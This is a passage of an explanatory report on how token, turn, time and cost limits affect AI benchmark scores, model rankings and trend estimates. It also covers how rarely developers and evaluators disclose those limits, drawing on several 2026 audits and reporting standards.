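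This relationship is better for spotting limits that are clearly too low than for choosing the right one. AISI based it on the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, so a typical run needs more. The data exclude tasks that no agent solved, some of which may have needed more tokens than the limits allowed. AISI also reports considerable variation around the trend, which it has checked only for cyber and software tasks.

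Extrapolating to much longer tasks is especially risky. Models needed 30 million tokens for The Last Ones, a 20-hour task. From that figure, the power law predicts that a 40-hour task would need 50 to 60 million tokens, but AISI's own rule of thumb for a week of work is billions of tokens. Token limits for week-long tasks could therefore differ by a factor of 20 or more, depending on which estimate the evaluator used.

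### Whether plateaus exist at practical budgets

Choosing a limit would be simple if every model's performance plateaued within an affordable budget. Brown argues that performance increasingly depends on inference compute, because longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents improve results. If that holds generally, many evaluations will run out of budget before performance plateaus. However, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports a plateau in every release period examined. That paper is about whether governments could still control dangerous AI by limiting training compute, given that developers might make up for less training with more inference compute.

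Ruiloba Portilla used published results on four question-and-answer benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model used, averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this for models released in each half-year. As token use increases, the average scores rise at first, then level off or fall.

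This method gives only weak evidence about limits. The bands contain different models, so the curve doesn't show what happens when one model gets a larger budget. A weak model that produces needlessly long outputs can land in the highest band and lower that band's average. Bands with few results would also tend to look worse, because the ten best of 50 models will usually beat the ten best of 12, even if the two groups are equally good on average.

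The budgets are also small by the standards of agent evaluations. Ruiloba Portilla reports that one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. This appears to be the total for all 198 questions, or about 8,000 tokens per question. A plateau on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence about a hacking task with a limit of 50 million tokens.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a plateau. Ruiloba Portilla often treats diminishing returns as evidence of one, but a curve that gains 4 points with every doubling of tokens has diminishing returns per token and still never levels off. Ruiloba Portilla does find that newer models' scores peak at higher token counts on most of the benchmarks, and acknowledges that the data are sparse and leave out repeated sampling.

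*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile the two positions. Developers train reasoning models on tasks that each use up to a certain amount of computation. Early models such as OpenAI's o1 apparently stopped improving past that amount. If almost all of a model's training used no more than 100,000 tokens per task, an early model would gain nothing from a limit of 1 million tokens, while a newer one might continue to improve. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving beyond the training amount "compute extrapolation" and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

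The models' release dates fit reasonably well with the idea that newer models gain more from larger budgets. Much of Ruiloba Portilla's data comes from models released in late 2024 and 2025, and AISI saw a change in cyber tasks with models from November 2025. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested leveled off early, while newer ones mostly continued to improve. AISI has since reported still higher cyber scores from the latest models at budgets above 100 million tokens.

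But newer models do level off on some tests, including HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, the one benchmark in both analyses, five of six models leveled off before 5 million tokens when they received no feedback. Brown's argument therefore applies better to long tasks where an agent can test its work, especially in cybersecurity, than to questions a model answers without tools.

An outside evaluator can't know in advance whether a limit will be high enough for a particular model. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used per task in training, and Tillman expects gains to stop at different points in different domains. Tillman suspects that in some cases they may continue up to a thousand to a million times the training amount, which is far more than any evaluator could afford to test.

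## Comparing models when limits differ

The same limit can stop one model partway through a task and leave another with plenty to spare. Changing the limit can therefore widen, close or reverse the gap between two models' scores.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it looked like a small improvement over GPT-5.4 on several benchmarks and a large one on a few others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) includes these scores:

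| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 52.1% | 52.2% | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 58.6% | 0.9 |
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | 79.0% | 81.8% | 2.8 |
| OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks | 83.7% | 88.1% | 4.4 |
| TerminalBench | 75.1% | 82.7% | 7.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 73.3% | 85.0% | 11.7 |

Noam Brown's June 2026 essay uses GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as an example. Their scores were close when each model was scored at its own maximum, but far apart at equal numbers of tokens. OpenAI ran both models at its "xhigh" reasoning effort and gave no token budgets with the scores. It said that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on three coding benchmarks while using fewer tokens, so those scores do not compare the models at equal token use. The shared "xhigh" label doesn't show that the models had the same token budget, because,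 as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out, OpenAI does not disclose the budgets behind its effort settings.

When the lower-scoring of two models uses more tokens, the gap between their scores can understate the gap at equal token use. Suppose an older model scores 3 points below a newer one but uses three times as many tokens, and its score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. If it used the same number of tokens as the newer model, it would score about 5 points lower, and the gap would grow to about 8 points.

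Other evidence fits Brown's account. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%. This 19-point gap is much wider than the gaps in OpenAI's cyber results, though the difference could come from the tasks as well as the tokens. AISI's chart for The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, is closer to a direct test because it plots progress against tokens used. monkfrom.earth's blog post *GPT-5.5 AISI cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.4 as well below GPT-5.5 on that chart. *GPT-5.5 capabilities and reactions*, a LessWrong post, found that nearly everyone considered the new model a solid upgrade, although users may have been responding to things that benchmarks don't measure.

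### Rankings that change with the budget

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested whether changing the token limit can change which model scores highest. They gave four open-weight models 2,017 questions from the benchmarks GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (competition maths) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). They asked every question under seven reply limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and collected 56,476 replies. They counted a reply as wrong if the limit cut it off before a final answer.

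The table shows the leader at four of the limits. An asterisk marks a lead over the second-placed model that was not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8%* |
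| GPQA Diamond | Llama 3 8B, 7.1%* | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0%* |

The ranking clearly reverses on GSM8K, where Llama 3.3 70B was about 14 points ahead of GPT-OSS 20B at 256 tokens and about 17 points behind it at 4,096. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-OSS 20B's lead at 4,096 tokens could be chance. Llama 3 8B's lead on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens is statistically significant but means little, because at that limit the benchmark mostly measures which model finishes its reply. Llama 3 8B scored 21.2%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing on four-option questions.

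Unfinished replies still affected the comparison at the highest limit, 4,096 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 32B, which reasons at length before answering, ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B led overall, but Qwen3 32B led with 86.7% on the questions that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both results legitimate because the first measures the ability to answer within the budget and the second measures the ability to answer given enough tokens. The second result, like any score that leaves out unfinished runs, is biased toward easier questions.

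Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report 1,193 cases in which a model finished with a right answer at one limit and a wrong answer at a higher one. Random variation is a likelier explanation than overthinking, which is what they call it. Their prompts did not mention the limit and they set the models' randomness to zero, so in theory a reply that ended within 256 tokens should have been identical at 4,096. In practice models still vary at that setting, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Agents That Matter*. About 60% of the cases came from Llama 3 8B, the only model they accessed through three different providers.

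Random variation can also reorder models when nothing else changes. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking models from repeated trials. With one trial per question, even the best methods reached a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only about 0.86. Ignoring ties, this means about 7% of pairs of models were in a different order. A swap between two models a point apart is therefore weak evidence that the budget matters, but noise can't plausibly explain a 31-point swing like the one on GSM8K.

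### Equal budgets, plateaus and equal costs

Three kinds of comparison can be fair, and each answers a different question. Take two invented models. Model A makes progress quickly and levels off early, while model B is slower but gets further:

| Token limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 45% | 35% |
| 20 million | 48% | 55% |
| 50 million | 48% | 60% |
| 100 million | 48% | 60% |

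Comparing models at equal budgets shows which one does more with the same allowance, but the result can depend on the budget. At 5 million tokens A wins by 10 points, and at 20 million B wins by 7. Anyone who publishes only one of these results determines which model looks better, perhaps without realizing it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide shared range. The rest of the setup has to match too, which is rare. When Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they found that only two of its nine benchmarks had existing results for four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold.

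Comparing each model at its plateau shows which one can do more when tokens are not the constraint. B leads by 12 points. This is the most useful comparison for judging what a well-funded attacker could do, and the budgets can differ as long as both models have leveled off. If an evaluator had stopped B at 5 million tokens and A at 50 million, and reported each result as the model's best, A would seem to lead by 13 points.

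Comparing models at equal cost shows which one to buy. Suppose model A costs $0.50 per million tokens and model B costs $2. With a $10 limit, A gets 20 million tokens and scores 48%, while B gets 5 million and scores 35%. B would score higher than A if both got 20 million tokens, or enough for their scores to plateau. If the prices were swapped, B would score 55% and A 45% with the same $10 limit.

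In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues identified the models on each benchmark's "frontier", meaning that no other model or mixture of models scored higher for the same number of tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks, but on the dollar frontier in only one. It cost 12 times as much as GPT-5 per input token and 7.5 times as much per output token. Rankings by cost can also go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so the same dollar limit would later have bought five times as many tokens.

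Models can also rank differently when their scores are compared against time rather than cost. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots systems' scores against both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is among the efficient choices for time but not for cost, and the reverse is true of o4-mini-deep-research.

*AI Agents That Matter* recommends measuring cost in dollars for buying decisions but advises against it for scientific comparisons of models, because prices change and large developers may benefit from economies of scale. Tokens are a more stable measure, although a token is not quite the same unit for every model.

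### Trends over time

Changing limits can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. If an evaluator tests last year's model with a limit of 2 million tokens and this year's with 10 million, part of the apparent progress comes from the higher limit. Keeping the limit fixed avoids this, but it tends to understate progress on tasks where newer models gain more from higher limits.

Different limits can change a model's result as much as many months of progress would. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study of AI hacking abilities, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours at a 50% success rate. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. The summary also reports that the time horizon of recent models doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about 10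 months, longer than the 5.7 months by which the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the best closed models.

The larger budget may not account for all of the improvement, since rerunning only the failed tasks also gave the model a second attempt at them. Even so, comparing one model's figure from before the rerun with another's from after it would be badly misleading.

### The case for tight limits

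Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to set a limit well below the point where scores level off. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues make the best-known argument for doing so, which is that if spending is unrestricted, developers can raise scores simply by retrying, and a leaderboard will reward whoever spends the most. They cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on its first attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

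Retrying can also make a new agent design look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues retested three elaborate coding agents, which debug their programs, reflect on mistakes or explore several solutions, on the 164 problems of HumanEval. They compared these agents with simple methods, including "warming", which asked the same model again if its program failed the example tests, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Without the costs, a reader might have credited the agents' scores to sophisticated planning and reflection. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agent evaluations must control for cost even if money is not a concern.

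This argument is strong for deciding which design is better or which product to buy. It is weaker for judging what a determined person could do with a model, because an attacker doesn't care whether success came from clever planning or from the fortieth retry. The argument also doesn't require a low cap, because evaluators can plot scores against cost instead, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with cost per task on its ARC-AGI leaderboard. OpenAI's launch table gives no cost for the two ARC-AGI-2 scores above, so readers can't tell from it how much of the 11.7-point gain a user would have to pay for.

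Tight limits also let evaluators test more models on more tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. AISI's tests with 50 million tokens averaged roughly $10 per run, and at that price the same money would have paid for only 4,000 runs. Kapoor and colleagues, who ran the leaderboard, still left Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

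In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it caps cyber runs at 2.5 million tokens to make results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The cap also keeps time horizons measurable, because if a model solves nearly every task, the data contain no task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests can't show whether a model that solves it would fail at 20 hours or at 200.

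The cap only postpones this problem. AISI has six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt despite the cap. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Longer tasks would be a better solution, and AISI is developing harder tests.

A score obtained under a tight limit is a sound measure of performance under that limit, provided the limit is reported with it. AISI does this well in its example of how to read its results. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in its suite. Without the token figure, readers could mistake 16 minutes for the limit of the model's ability.

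### Telling the model its budget

A model that isn't told its limit can't plan around it the way a person in a timed exam can, by skipping a hard question or writing down a rough answer near the end. Guedes de Souza and Panisson cut replies off at 256 tokens without warning, so their ranking at that limit partly reflects which models happen to write short solutions. Qwen3 32B got 7.7% on GSM8K, but might have scored far higher if it had been asked to be brief.

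If evaluators tell an agent its token budget, it may pace itself to fit, so its score partway through a long run is a poor substitute for its score in a separate test with a smaller budget. Suppose an agent with 10 million tokens uses the first 2 million to read a large codebase, leaving its score at 0% at that point. Told that it had only 2 million, it might have read three files, tried the obvious fix and solved a quarter of the tasks. It would be unfair to compare that 0% with another model's score from a test with a 2-million-token limit.

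An agent that knows it has little time may also give up on a task it could have finished, as some did in the RoboARC robot puzzles. To compare models at equal budgets, evaluators therefore need to give every model the same information about the limit and, if the models can see the limit, run separate tests at each budget.

A model told its limit may still fail to keep to it. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), prompts told a model how many tokens it could use for thinking. At a budget of 4,096 tokens, 11 of the 12 remaining errors came from reasoning that the limit had cut off. Evaluators can reasonably count poor pacing as a weakness if the model will face similar limits in real use, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the subject.

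Scores also depend on how an evaluation treats attempts that reach the limit. In one version of the prompt, the researchers added a sentence to any reasoning that was cut off, stating that time was short and the model had to answer from its thinking so far. Three of the cut-off attempts had been checking the same work over and over, and all three still produced the right answer. An evaluator who scored every unfinished attempt as zero would have counted them as failures.

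## What published evaluation reports disclose

Readers need to know the limits behind each score to make any of these comparisons, but published reports often omit them. A developer may report a time limit for one benchmark and not mention any limit for another on the same page.

### A survey of 61 sources

The most direct evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who looked up how others had run the benchmarks used in their own study. They recorded 89 test setups from 61 sources, most published between early 2025 and spring 2026. The table shows how many sources left out each item.

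| Item | Sources that did not state it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | 57 | 93% |
| Cost limit | 57 | 93% |
| Time limit | 47 | 77% |
| Token limit | 42 | 69% |
| Runs per task | 34 | 56% |
| Submissions per run | 28 | 46% |

The sources include papers that introduced benchmarks, developers' system cards and launch announcements, leaderboards, and posts by evaluators such as Epoch AI. Each row of the survey covers one source and one benchmark, so Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 counts twice, for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Because of such repeats, the 61 sources are about 53 separate documents. McFadyen and colleagues give the number of sources as both 60 and 61 in the same caption, but switching between the two figures changes no percentage by more than 2 points.

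Some of the blanks are less serious than they look. If an evaluator set no cap and didn't say so, the entry is blank even though there was no cap to report. The paper that introduced TerminalBench 2.0 states that it had no token cap, so its entry isn't blank. Turn limits also make little sense for a test where the model answers each question in one reply, as on HealthBench. Excluding the HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam rows changes little, though, because the turn limit is blank in 44 of the remaining 47.

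A report may also omit a limit because the evaluation used the benchmark's published default. The TerminalBench leaderboard doesn't allow entrants to change its time limits, so a developer that reports a TerminalBench score without a time limit may have used the standard one. Readers can't be sure, because developers can publish a score in a launch announcement without submitting it to the leaderboard.

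Other entries make disclosure look better than it is. Eight of the 14 sources listed as having a time limit are Epoch AI posts and pages that give only a 30-second timeout for each tool call. Without them, 90% of sources state no time limit for the run, and the six that do all concern TerminalBench. The survey also lists a $60 cost cap for AISI's cyber tests, but $60 was roughly the highest cost of any run. The "~$80" entry for The Last Ones also looks like an estimate of spending, which would leave the $2 limit in the SWE-Bench Pro paper as the only clear cost cap in the table.

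The appendix also has a small inconsistency. McFadyen and colleagues write that the original FrontierMath paper specified no fixed budget per run, but their table gives it a limit of 10,000 tokens. The table's caption doesn't explain who read the sources or whether anyone checked the entries. The lead authors work at AISI, which wants evaluators to disclose limits, so they had some reason to look for gaps in disclosure. But the table shows gaps at their own institute too, with completely blank rows for AISI's 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

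Individual cells are therefore worth checking before use, but mistakes are unlikely to account for the overall result. Even if a third of the 42 missing token limits were mistakes, 46% of sources would still lack one. Of the table's 60 rows, 21 list none of the six items.

### The same benchmark in different reports

SWE-Bench Pro has 20 rows in the survey, more than any other benchmark. The paper that introduced it provides the most complete disclosure, stating limits of 50 turns and $2, with one submission and one run per task. Scale AI's leaderboard also states one submission and one run per task, along with a range of 50 to 250 turns.

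The other rows contain very little information. Zhipu AI gave a limit of 32,000 output tokens for GLM-5.1, which probably applies to a single reply. Google DeepMind stated that Gemini 3.1 Pro had one submission and one run, but gave no limit on the run itself. The software company Blitzy stated only that it allowed one submission. The LLM-Stats leaderboard and 14 announcements, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, stated none of the six items. Readers comparing the models' software engineering ability from these announcements cannot tell how many turns each model was allowed.

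Epoch AI reported a limit of 100,000 tokens on FrontierMath in its posts on o3-mini, o4-mini and Grok 4, published from March to July 2025. By November 2025, when it tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the limit was 1 million. Because Epoch disclosed both limits, readers can see that Gemini 3 Pro had ten times the limit Grok 4 had and allow for this when comparing their scores. Anthropic and OpenAI published FrontierMath scores around the same time without giving a token limit, so readers can't make the same adjustment for those scores.

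### Who states limits

Developers and evaluators differ clearly in what they disclose when the survey's 60 rows are sorted by publisher. The table counts how many rows state each item, excluding timeouts for single tool calls.

| Publisher | Rows | Token limit | Turn limit | Time limit | Submissions | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and software firms | 35 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
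| Epoch AI and AISI | 15 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| Papers introducing benchmarks | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Leaderboards | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Epoch AI and AISI stated a token limit in 11 of 15 rows, while developers did so in 3 of 35. This comparison somewhat overstates how readily the evaluators disclose limits. One of AISI's rows comes from a post about the effect of token budgets, which would have been hard to write without stating them, and Epoch AI's nine rows mostly repeat the same setup. Epoch AI also left the token limit out of a January 2026 post about a record score by GPT-5.2 Pro.

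All four developer rows with a time limit are for Anthropic's TerminalBench results. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a limit of 1 million tokens per task, the benchmark's own time limits, one submission and at least five runs. It also described a setup for version 2.1 of the benchmark with time limits of up to four hours. In the same announcement, it published a SWE-Bench Pro score without stating any limits.

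The benchmark's rules probably explain some of this. TerminalBench's leaderboard fixes the time limits, the number of submissions (one) and the number of runs per task (five), so a developer that follows the rules can describe its setup by citing them. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind published TerminalBench scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without any of this information, so clear rules evidently do not ensure disclosure.

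### Government evaluators in 2026

More recent reports from government evaluators give limits in more detail, though not always. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. The appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these budgets for the agent tests:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Budget per task |
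|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewrites command-line programs in another language | 1 million weighted tokens |
| CTF-Archive | Solves capture-the-flag security problems | 1 million weighted tokens |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes reported faults in real software projects | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| ExploitBench | Builds attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 300 messages from the model |

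CAISI's weighted total counts output tokens in full, input tokens at 23% the first time they appear, and all input, including repeats, at a further 2%. The invented agent from earlier adds 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output to the conversation each turn. If its context window were large enough, 1 million weighted tokens would last it about 200 turns, in which it would process roughly 40 million tokens in total. A reader who saw "1M tokens" without the definition could underestimate the budget by a factor of 40.

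CAISI also warns that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. This is more candid than most reports are, but CAISI doesn't say how much of the difference comes from the budget, and readers can't work it out without knowing the other evaluators' limits. The assessment gives no time or cost limits.

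Two weeks later, the UK and US institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) stated a limit of 100 million tokens and ten attempts for The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

The same assessment gives no limit for ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In the earlier CAISI report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. GLM-5.2's two scores differ by 2.6 points, about a third of Kimi K3's lead over it. The difference might come from chance, more runs or a change in the limit, and one line about the setup would have helped readers tell which.

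The next table collects what some of the main publishers stated in reports from November 2025 to July 2026.

| Publisher | Report | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 launch | TerminalBench: the benchmark's time limits. SWE-Bench Pro: none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 launch | Reasoning effort, but no token budget |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | None for TerminalBench or SWE-Bench Pro |
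| Epoch AI | FrontierMath results for Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million tokens, 30 seconds per tool call |
| METR | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code | 8 million tokens |
| Scale AI | SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard | 50 to 250 turns |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Weighted tokens or messages, depending on the benchmark |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones: 100 million tokens. ExploitBench: none |

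Some research papers from 2026 disclose more than any of these organizations do. Gumus listed the message, token and time limits for the medical agents together, and *Agent in a Bottle* reports how many runs reached its token limit.

The US center may publish fewer assessments like the one of GLM-5.2, although it still seems to be producing guidance. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the center and now calls it CAISSI, lists draft guidance open for comment until February 2027 and an item on GLM-5.3, a model released in August.

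### What other audits found

Three other audits in 2026 examined how well evaluators document their work. They are broader than the survey by McFadyen and colleagues, but none measures disclosure of run limits as directly.

A practical problem prompted the smallest one. Two reports gave scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified for what was nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, the researchers still couldn't decide which to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and even the version of the official scaffold was hard to recover. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on five fields:

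- the version of the benchmark and the tasks used
- the scaffold, including the rule for stopping a run
- the model and its settings
- the cost of the runs
- a breakdown of the failures

Each field scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly disclosed and 1 if fully disclosed. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four papers on older benchmarks that don't test agents averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the tokens, money or time used to run the tests.

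The scaffold scores are less informative about limits because the stopping rule is only one of several items in that field. Full marks also required an exact identifier for the software environment, which no paper supplied. AgentBench, a set of tasks in eight environments, published its turn limits, which ranged from 8 to 35. It still got 0.5 for its scaffold, the same as six other papers.

AgentBench reported failures in more detail, counting the runs that exceeded the context window and the runs that exceeded the task limit separately from runs with invalid actions or badly formatted output. Readers need such counts to work out the range of possible scores under a higher limit. AgentBench was the only one of the eight agent papers to get full marks for its breakdown of failures. McFadyen and colleagues didn't record in their survey whether sources gave such counts.

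Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge several weaknesses in this pilot audit. A single auditor scored every paper once, and had to rely on the abstract and code repository for two of them, OSWorld and MLE-bench. The sample consists of papers that introduced benchmarks, but most scores that people cite come from later reports. The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20, partly because it tested models without an agent scaffold and so had no ordinary stopping rule to describe.

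The largest audit of results is by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026). In *Evaluation Cards*, they used a system that merges existing databases of evaluation scores to examine about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for the settings needed to repeat the test. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% of these combinations. For agent benchmarks, they also checked for a field describing the limits on the evaluation, which was always missing.

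Scale AI, AISI and CAISI all publish limits at least sometimes, so that 100% figure does not prove that nobody does. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards, community contributions and files converted from testing software, and a limit stated in the original report can be left out when results are entered into a database. They argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. This seems too strong for run limits, because a platform that drew on the original reports would include some of them. Still, their result shows that someone who consults the merged record instead of the original reports will probably find no limits.

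Their comparison of developers with outside evaluators is more convincing because it uses the same models and benchmarks for both. On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, outside evaluators filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, while developers filled in 0.0%. The survey by McFadyen and colleagues found a similar split, although lost information could contribute to the gap here too.

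Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of pairs had results from only one party, so readers rarely have a second score to check against. In 94 of the 181 cases where they could compare scores from several organizations on the same metric, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Different limits, prompts or scaffolds could explain some of these disagreements, but the missing fields make it impossible to separate their effects.

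Academic papers that test AI in fields such as medicine and law have similar gaps. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to screen 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied, such as reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

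Gringras and Salahshoor didn't check whether papers reported token, turn, cost or time limits, so their figures are only indirect evidence of how often papers do. They also had usable full texts for only about a quarter of the papers. Still, whether reasoning was on is a basic fact about a test, and Verma's results with Qwen3-8B show that the same token limit can be more than enough or far too small depending on that setting. Authors who don't report the setting seem unlikely to have stated the maximum reply length.

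### Why practice differs

None of these audits asked evaluators why they had left out their limits, so the explanations are partly inference.

Habits from older tests are one likely cause. When a model answers a multiple-choice question in a single reply, there are no turns to cap and the cost is negligible. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the scaffold field was introduced for agent evaluations and doesn't apply to the four older benchmarks they scored. Gringras and Salahshoor found that authors often report long-standing settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, but rarely report newer ones such as scaffolding. Norms are changing slowly, with the share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rising from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

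Evaluators also have no common place to report this information, and leaderboards, system cards, papers and company blogs use incompatible formats. Reuel and colleagues argue that another form would mostly duplicate work evaluators have already done, and note that evaluators haven't widely adopted such documentation in the past. They propose gathering the information automatically from existing records, which can work only if those records include the limits.

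Many of the gaps in reporting are probably simple omissions. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the 12 papers, and every score of zero was for a missing detail. They think changing the testing software to output these details automatically would help more than stricter peer review. Evaluators who use Inspect already have the limit data in their logs and only need to copy it into the report.

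Incentives may also discourage disclosure, especially of cost. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that researchers avoid publishing costs because they make the results look more expensive than the researchers would like. They label this as speculation, and their sample can't be used to test it. They also suspect that high costs lead some evaluators to run only part of a benchmark without saying so. If so, a report could omit both the limit on each run and the number of tasks behind the score.

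## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose

Shared reporting rules could prevent many of these omissions. Researchers and governments have published several guidelines since 2025, but none plainly requires every report to state every limit on a run. Some mention token or time limits but don't require evaluators to report them. Others call for reporting any setting that affects the result, which includes limits only if the evaluator thinks of them as settings.

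### Guidance that names limits

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Developers can follow a three-page template, and outsiders can use the standard's criteria to grade a developer's report. One problem they describe is that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or poor elicitation.

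Their summary checklist doesn't mention limits. The closest question is whether the report describes the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". In the full criteria, disclosing resource limits, such as a maximum time or number of tokens, counts toward full compliance but isn't a minimal requirement. A developer can therefore meet the minimum on elicitation without giving readers any way to judge whether a limit lowered the score.

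Other questions on the checklist could indirectly prompt developers to report limits. One asks which results would "rule out" a dangerous capability, which a developer could hardly answer well without considering how many runs a limit had stopped. Another asks for results under alternative testing conditions, which could include a score at a second token budget. A third asks how the human test differed from the AI test, and the answer should include any difference in time limits, such as eight hours for experts and 30 minutes for the model.

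The standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and its checklist gives multiple choice and short answers as examples of question types. Limits matter less for these questions than for long hacking or programming tasks. McCaslin and colleagues call the standard version 1, expect to update it, and think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

They also cite an earlier checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues, which includes compute budgets, and the earlier "Audit Cards" proposal by Staufer and colleagues, which includes resource constraints such as computing infrastructure. Both terms are less specific than a limit on a single run. A compute budget could mean the compute allowed for one attempt or the total the evaluator had for the whole project.

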